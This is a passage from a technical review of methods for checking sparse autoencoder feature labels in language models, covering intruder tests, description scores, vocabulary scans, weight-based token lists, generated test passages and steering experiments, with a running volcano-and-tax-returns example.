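Intruder detection uses neither clusters nor descriptions. In Paulo and Belrose's version, a judge reads five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at similar strengths, because they come from the same tenth of its activations. The judge tries to pick the fifth, the intruder, which activates only other features. The activating tokens in the four passages are highlighted, as are random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting doesn't reveal it. A judge who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time.

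Paulo and Belrose tried this on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They acted as judges and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to give lower scores but ranked the features in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good agreement given how noisy the human scores must be, since a score of 65% has a standard error of 11 to 15 percentage points with 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature.

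A feature with two coherent meanings can still score well. For the invented feature, the four activating passages share one topic in 25% of sets and split evenly between volcanoes and tax returns in 26%. A careful judge can find the intruder in all of these sets, because it is the only passage whose topic no other passage shares. In the other 49%, three passages are about one topic and one is about the other, so the judge has to guess between that one and the intruder. Overall accuracy is then about 76%, higher than the human average for real features. A high score therefore shows that the activating passages are recognisable, but they may not share a single meaning.

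Another version of the test can reveal a second meaning if the two meanings activate the feature at different strengths. All five passages activate the feature, but four come from one tenth of the activations, ranked by strength, and the model must find the one that comes from another. Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest 51% of the time. It found a strong one among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

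If the invented feature activated strongly on volcanoes and weakly on tax returns, the ordinary test would score it at nearly 100%, because every set would contain only one topic. This version would detect the difference between the topics. If both topics activate the feature equally, as assumed here, neither version would detect it. Taking the odd passage from a different context cluster would test that case directly.

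### What a low description score can reveal

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores to diagnose why a description fails:

- Clarity: does text written to fit the description activate the feature more than random text?
- Responsiveness: in natural text, do passages that express the concept activate the feature more than passages that don't?
- Purity, as before: are the strongest activations only on passages with the concept?
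- Faithfulness: does changing the feature's activation make the model write more about the concept?

The scores are more informative together than individually. One feature is active on the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts rarely uses that phrase. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages that activate the feature contain the word "belt". Another feature responds to "each" and to many unrelated words, which lowers clarity and purity. A description that is too broad lowers responsiveness and purity.

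If the invented feature were labeled "volcanic eruptions", its clarity would be close to 1, because text about volcanoes activates it. In a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive passages, its purity would be about 0.7, because 30 of the active passages are about tax. Each volcano passage would rank above all the inactive passages and, on average, half of the tax passages, so its responsiveness would be 0.77. High clarity with low purity therefore suggests that the label is correct but incomplete.

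Changing the label to "volcanic eruptions or tax returns" would raise all three scores to nearly 1 without changing the feature. Puri and colleagues accept features that represent unrelated topics, as long as the description names them all. A high purity score therefore doesn't show that a feature is monosemantic.

These scores can reveal mistakes that simulation misses. Puri and colleagues examined existing descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These descriptions were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

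The results also depend on the model that rates the passages. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of passages without the concept and 79% of those that clearly expressed it, but on only 45% of the ambiguous ones. An evaluator that wrongly rates ambiguous passages as clear cases will distort the scores.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to tests that only check whether a feature is active. They imagine a feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, and is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably mention neither, so the label "Socrates" would seem perfect. Detection tests usually avoid this by including passages where the feature is active, but the score of 0.85 for "volcanic eruptions" shows that they can still be too lenient.

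In Zhang and Wang's own test, DAME, a language model reads the description and tries to rank three passages with low, medium and high activations. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. If the low passage is inactive and topic has no effect on strength, a model given a complete description of the invented feature would succeed half the time, because it could identify the low passage but would have to guess the order of the other two. With "volcanic eruptions" as the description, it would succeed only 36.5% of the time. This is a clearer warning than detection gives, but like FADE, DAME tests the description more than the feature, since a complete description of a feature with one meaning would also score 50%.

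DAME is part of a wider proposal about what makes a good set of features. Zhang and Wang want each feature to represent one concept and each concept to have one feature, with no concepts missing, no unused features, and few features active at once. They also argue that some features matter more than others, and they measure this by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation.

Across more than 600 SAEs, DAME's average accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small but appears in 65% of the SAEs, and it persists when dominant features are compared with others that are active equally often. It was 5.1 points for top-k SAEs, while JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference. In 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, the dominant features were also less likely to be active only within one concept. This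 is better evidence of mixing because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

### Sorting the failures by hand

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a feature's contexts beside descriptions by three language models and relies on the user to decide what went wrong. The user first looks for pairs of similar features that divide one concept arbitrarily, then checks whether the descriptions fit the remaining features. If they don't, the user decides whether the descriptions missed a pattern or there was none.

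Three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. They gave final labels to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest.

| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the contexts | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
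| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared spelling or word form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The contexts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

Comparing neighbouring features comes first because it can reveal problems that separate descriptions miss. For example, one feature is active on words such as "station" and "Stanford", and its neighbour is active on "state". Each has a reasonable description, but only a reader who sees both will notice that the first seems to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which looks like absorption.

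Between 18% and 24% of the labels that the three experts assigned by hand were "noisy activation". The experts' totals suggest that nearly half of the features are noisy, but that figure comes mostly from the classifier, which was not very accurate. The true share could still be higher than 18% to 24%, because the hand-labelled features weren't a random sample.

To check the labels, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 independently labelled 233 features that the experts had inspected, and the researcher decided the final labels. Macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the five categories and is 1 for perfect labels, was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' manual labels and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Combining all three experts' labels gave 0.62. A single expert's overall score was about 0.4, and most of the improvement came from replacing the classifier's labels, since all 233 features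 then had a manual label.

An automatic baseline that used only scores reached 0.36. It recognised 10% of the noisy features and accepted 58% of them as well explained. A stricter threshold might have caught more of them, because the default threshold for an average description score was 0.35, below the 0.5 that guessing gives.

The invented feature doesn't fit neatly into any category. It would count as well explained if the descriptions named both topics, but as missed context if they named only volcanoes. An expert who expected a single pattern might call it noisy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features may need their own category, so their count of noisy features can't be used as a count of mixed ones.

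The order in which people read the evidence may matter too. One expert read the descriptions before the contexts and later reversed three decisions. The other two looked for a pattern in the contexts first and didn't have this problem.

### Does a larger SAE separate the meanings?

If a feature really is mixed, a different SAE might separate its meanings. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the neurons of Gemma 2 2B with the features of SAEs of two sizes, using five datasets with labelled classes such as parts of speech or news topics. For each class, they selected the 80 neurons or features with the highest mean activation, then calculated the share of all those selected that were in the top 80 for every class. For parts of speech, this share was about 38% for neurons and 18% for an SAE with 16,384 features.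 In all five datasets, it was lower still for an SAE with about 65,000 features.

This measure can produce both false positives and false negatives. A feature for legal language may be active on both nouns and verbs without being mixed, and the volcano and tax feature would not look mixed in a dataset where both topics had the same label.

Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how well a unit's activation strength distinguishes between k classes:

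separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of the combined distribution of activations minus the average entropy of the separate classes' distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For parts of speech, the average JSD was 0.343 for neurons, 0.539 for the smaller SAE and 0.600 for the larger one. The order was the same for the other datasets.

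A feature can score 1 and still have more than one meaning. The invented feature would score 0 on volcanoes and tax returns because it activates equally strongly on both. If its activations were always between 8 and 10 on volcanoes and between 2 and 4 on tax returns, it would score 1, but its token list would still mix the two.

The score also favours rare features. Any unit active on only one class gets a perfect score of 1, so a feature that is active just once in the dataset does too. If this happened to 39% of the features in the larger SAE, the part-of-speech score would reach 0.600 even if the rest were no better than neurons.

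Another experiment supports the SAEs more strongly. The researchers tried to stop the model from recognising one class while keeping its ability to recognise the others. With their method, which reduces an activation more if its strength is typical of the unwanted class, SAEs did better than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in only 19 when the selected units were switched off completely. This suggests that classes are easier to separate by activation strength in SAE features than in neurons, but that many SAE features still respond to more than one class.

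A larger SAE can also split features in unhelpful ways. Zhang and Wang describe two features from an SAE for Pythia-160M that has about 65,000 features. One is active on "the" and the other mainly on possessives such as "whose". They are active together on only 7 of 366 tokens, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one raised the model's score for the same test word by about 0.6. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. The split is unhelpful because both features have much the same effect on the output, even though their contexts differ.

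### Two descriptions, a new label or a new SAE

For the volcano and tax feature, it is usually sensible to keep two descriptions if both clusters reappear in a fresh sample, each description predicts activations on its own topic, and together they cover nearly all of the feature's activity. The label should list the topics separately, with their shares of 70% and 30%, because a broader phrase such as "informative writing" would also cover much text on which the feature is inactive.

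A label should be rejected if it describes one cluster and the remaining contexts have no recognisable pattern. For example, "volcanic eruptions" would be the wrong label for a feature with 30% of its activations on text about volcanoes and the rest on miscellaneous text, even if its top ten contexts were all about volcanoes. If the clusters differ only in topic and the activating token stays the same, a description of the token and its immediate context should replace all the cluster descriptions.

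Retraining an SAE takes a lot of compute and changes its other features too, so one mixed feature is rarely a good enough reason to do it. Retraining makes more sense if many of the features needed for a task are mixed, or if the mixed ones are among the most dominant. Kim and colleagues recommend retraining for noisy features, because better prompts can't create a pattern that isn't there, but they didn't test whether it works. If a wider SAE already exists for the same layer, running it on the 1,000 passages is a quick first test. If one of its features is active only on the volcano passages and another only on the tax passages, that is a good reason to switch to it. If several of its features each still respond to both topics, more width alone hasn't solved the problem, and a different sparsity setting or design may be worth trying.

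## How can an interpretation be tested beyond the corpus it came from?

Clustering a feature's contexts or switching to a wider SAE can reveal its separate meanings, but both methods depend on the passages a researcher happened to collect. The feature may respond to words absent from those passages. It may also stay inactive on many passages that fit its label, which readers of top contexts can't notice because they see only text that activates it. Other tests avoid these problems by using specially chosen inputs, the model's weights, or changes to the feature itself.

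### Three claims in one label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a feature for harmful requests. Someone who uses that label could mean any of three things:

| Claim | Evidence against it | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| When the feature is active, the text contains a harmful request | The feature is active on harmless text | Try many other inputs |
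| When the text contains a harmful request, the feature is active | The feature is inactive on some harmful requests | Write new requests and count how many activate it |
| The feature makes the model treat a request as harmful | Changing the feature has no such effect | Strengthen or remove the feature |

Any of these can be true without the others. A feature that is active only on requests for bomb-making instructions is never active on harmless text, but it is also inactive on most harmful requests. It might also have no effect on whether the model refuses.

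### Trying every token in the vocabulary

A full-vocabulary scan finds activating tokens without a corpus. The researcher puts each token into the same short template, runs the model, and records the feature's activation on it. The simplest template is a start-of-text marker followed by the token. The scan tests rare tokens as often as common ones, and one scan can cover all of an SAE's features.

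*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such scans in DAFI, a language-model agent that interprets features. DAFI describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. It then tests these descriptions and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds.

For one feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the word "the" dominated the 45 examples on Neuronpedia. The scan found 22 activating tokens, none of which appeared in those examples. They include "InThe" (activation 40.25) and the Italian words "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel". The agent's most specific description was Italian words such as "nel" and "nella". Every passage written to fit this description activated the feature, and none of the near misses did.

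The description may be too narrow despite its perfect score. "Nel", "nella" and "nei" all mean "in the", so the feature may respond to that phrase in several languages. The "the" in the corpus examples can't be one of the 22 tokens, so it doesn't activate the feature on its own. If it usually follows "in", the corpus and the scan show the same pattern. The scan couldn't test the English phrase because it takes two tokens and the template has room for only one. The contexts of the 45 examples would show whether this broader description is right.

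A scan with a short template can also find no activating tokens, which shows only that no token activates the feature in that template. Another layer 18 feature was inactive on all 255,994 tokens in the simplest template. When the agent put "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". The agent had to find a suitable word first, because trying every pair of tokens would take more than 65 billion sequences. Activating inputs are even harder to find this way for features that depend on a longer passage. For example, the "board" feature that works by induction responds to "black" only after an earlier "blackboard".

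Scans also don't show how often a token activates the feature in ordinary text. In an earlier trial with six templates, the PHP keyword "endforeach" was one of the two tokens that most strongly activated a layer 6 feature in every template. But it didn't appear in the feature's Neuronpedia examples, so it may account for very little of the feature's usual activity.

The first scan processes 0.51 million token positions, compared with 4.72 million for Neuronpedia's corpus. Liu and colleagues report an 87.4% reduction for a single feature, but this figure averages the extra scans over all 100 features in the experiment, and only five needed any. For those five, the average reduction was about 54%. Interpreting all 100 features took 86% more positions than reading Neuronpedia's corpus once.

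The final descriptions scored slightly higher when the agent started from Neuronpedia's examples (91.4%) than when it started from a scan (88.5%). Each score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: how many of the passages written to fit the description activate the feature, and how many of the near misses don't. Both scores may be somewhat too high because the agent uses the same tests to choose its best attempt.

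### Reading token lists from the weights

Some token lists require neither a corpus nor a run of the model. For a feature with encoder direction e and decoder direction d, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* calculates two scores for each token t:

output score = uₜ · d

input score = vₜ · e

The model uses the vector uₜ to predict the token, and vₜ represents the token before the first layer. The output score is essentially the logit weight on a feature dashboard, except that the paper first normalises d.

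Another way is to list the tokens whose input vectors are closest to the feature's direction. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* presents a tool that does this for Gemma 2B, and reports that tokens near the centroid, the average of all token vectors, appear near the top of almost any such list. This is probably because all token vectors share a component, and those near the centroid contain little else. The tool normally adds the centroid to the feature's direction, so the point it measures distances from also has that component.

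The tool corrects for this by dividing by the distance to the centroid:

score = D(feature, token)ᵏ / D(centroid, token)

D is cosine distance, or one minus cosine similarity, and the lowest scores rank first. The user chooses k. These invented numbers show its effect:

| Token | Distance from feature | Distance from centroid | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant word | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
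| Token near the centroid | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| Unusual word | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

When tokens are ranked by distance alone, the token near the centroid comes second. With k = 1 it drops to last, but the unusual word comes first only because it is far from the centroid. With k = 2 the relevant word comes first again. A large enough k restores the original order, including the high rank of the token near the centroid. Getting a relevant list often takes some experimentation with k and other settings, but adjusting them until the list matches a label does not test the label.

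The method works best for features that respond to a particular word or sequence of letters. The creator was surprised that the list for one layer 10 feature contained no numbers. A commenter suggested that the feature responds to numbers only where they are likely to be years, so "94" on its own would not be close to its direction.

None of these lists directly shows what activates a feature. The decoder direction is not used to calculate the activation, so a list based on it shows which tokens the feature promotes or resembles. A list based on the encoder direction comes closer, but the encoder is applied to the activation vector at its own layer, which contains information from earlier tokens, whereas vₜ represents the token without context.

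*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* also measures how many features have a coherent list of promoted tokens. The top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar vectors, and a few tokens must stand out from the rest of the top 100. The paper sets each cut-off at the median for one layer. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B meet this standard. For the 9B model, the share ranges from 10% to 50.5% depending on how strict the cut-offs are. The spelling rule may exclude meaningful lists, such as the names of different animals.

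In Llama 3.1 8B, lists based on the encoder are often coherent in early layers but almost never after the first third of the model. Lists of promoted tokens are rarely coherent in early layers, but more than half are coherent in the last layer. Someone who used only one kind of list could wrongly conclude that many layers have no interpretable features.

The researchers tested the lists of promoted tokens by removing features, as Cho and colleagues did for single-token features. In the passage where each feature was most active, they measured how much removing it changed the logit of its top promoted token. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a control feature. The effect is clear, but the comparison favours the features with coherent lists, because each was tested where it was most active and on its own top token. The controls had decoder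 directions of similar length but only had to be active at the same position. Removing a feature can't test the encoder lists, because it doesn't show what activates the feature.

A feature may have a clear function even if the tokens it promotes don't form a coherent list. For example, some features influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Removing these features typically changed the attention pattern about 100 times as much as removing controls did.

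### Writing new passages

Tian and colleagues measure a feature's sensitivity, or how reliably it activates on text similar to its known examples. For each feature, they collect 15 activating passages and shorten them to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. GPT-4.1 mini then writes ten similar passages without seeing a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these ten that activate it.

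They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, and most of the features they tested scored well. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since a feature that responds to 70% of suitable passages has a 15% probability of activating on five or fewer out of ten. Its probability of activating on two or fewer is about 0.2%, so the 23 are stronger evidence that a feature can have a clear label and still miss most of the text that fits it.

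The fault could have been in the new passages, so human judges compared 62 that failed to activate the feature with the original examples, without knowing which were generated. They rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features. Absorption by narrower features is one possible cause.

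Average sensitivity is lower in wider SAEs. However, features qualified for the test only if they had 15 examples in two million tokens and at least 90% of the shortened passages still activated them. In the million-feature SAE, only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features qualified. The test therefore excludes many features that are rare or need a long context, and it excludes more of them in wider SAEs. It also doesn't measure whether a feature activates on unrelated text. A feature that was active on all text would have perfect sensitivity, and one that responds to two unrelated topics could too.

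*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses newly written text to improve descriptions. It trains a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction. This model proposes several descriptions, and another model writes texts to fit each one. A description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. Two rounds of training then make the first model more likely to produce descriptions with higher scores.

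In several published examples, text written from an earlier label didn't activate the feature at all. The first two labels come from Neuronpedia, and the others from SAEExplainer before it was trained on activation scores.

| Label whose text failed | Label whose text activated the feature |
|---|---|
| Coding syntax, web development or programming instructions | The Dart programming language and its core library |
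| Third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | Film titles that include "Hates" |
| Naval ships and their specifications | Shipbuilding for the Royal Navy, including cancelled ships |
| HTML tags and their attributes | HTML tags for superscript |

He and colleagues call the verb label a false abstraction, but it was too broad rather than completely wrong, because "hates" is itself a third-person verb ending in "-s". The test sentence used other verbs, such as "checks" and "signs". The new label may be too narrow. Its test text contains "Hates" three times, always in a film title, so testing whether the title matters would require a sentence like "she hates mornings".

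The training score also has a weakness. One successful text is enough to give a description a high score, so naming many specific terms gives it more chances. The full Dart description mentions a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts, and the test sentence includes all of them. That sentence produced an activation of 135.54, above the highest value of 80.589 recorded on Neuronpedia, but this doesn't show which terms were responsible.

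One way to test a label is to write new text from it and measure how reliably that text activates the feature. On this measure, SAEExplainer scored 46% for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 40% for the best alternative and 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels. When such a text fails, the label may be wrong or too broad, or the feature may have low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues' method can help distinguish these cases. If passages modelled on the examples activate the feature but passages written from the label don't, the problem is probably the label. In their early experiments, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

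### Changing the feature

Even a label that correctly predicts when a feature is active may not describe its effect. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 215 Gemma features whose descriptions of both had passed their tests:

- For 29.3% of the features, the meanings were the same. One is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
- For 63.7%, they were different but related. One is active on tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai".
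- For 7%, there was no established connection. One is active on "progress" and promotes "whilst" and "enquiry".

The exact shares are uncertain because two researchers who independently classified 40 features agreed on only 70% of them. Still, one label is often not enough to describe both what activates a feature and what effect it has. The "reputation" feature in Gemma 2 9B is an extreme case because only its effect is easy to describe.

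A feature's effect can also depend on how strongly a researcher changes it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, add a multiple of the decoder direction to the model's activation vectors, a technique called steering:

x′ = x + c · d/‖d‖

They vary the strength c, which can be negative, and compare steering one feature, several features together, and random directions.

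One feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B is labelled as representing disclaimers that the model is an AI and comparisons with humans. At c = −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. However, the share written as a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, which the label gives no reason to expect. The text was about as varied as normal, so the model hadn't simply broken down. At least 61% of the answers must have contained both the "we" voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer.

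A negative c can also do more than switch a feature off. A feature's activation never falls below zero, but subtraction can push the vector past zero in the opposite direction, which may have its own meaning. The "we" voice may therefore come from that opposite direction rather than from the feature being active.

The result for a disclaimer feature in Qwen3-1.7B is harder to interpret. Strengthening the feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% at c = 500 and to zero at c = 1,000, when it should have increased it. At c = 500, the model often wrote in a contemplative, philosophical voice, and only 12 of 96 answers met the study's standard for intact text, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for loops and very short answers flagged none of the 96 steered answers. The change may therefore be partly a sign of damage. Researchers who rely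 on such checks could mistake damaged text for a meaningful effect.

Testing features one at a time can also miss functions that several share. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless codes, such as "Vc. 100+" in a recipe for tomato soup. Random directions that distorted the vectors about as much produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers, and suppressing five other sets of three features produced none in 360. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, suppressing one feature more strongly did about as much damage as suppressing three.

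These experiments don't show how often labels fail to predict a feature's effects. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other clear case of this, but strong steering usually damages Qwen's text, so the search could easily have missed some. The labels also came from the models' own answers to a small set of prompts, and a label based on a large corpus might already have mentioned the "we" voice.
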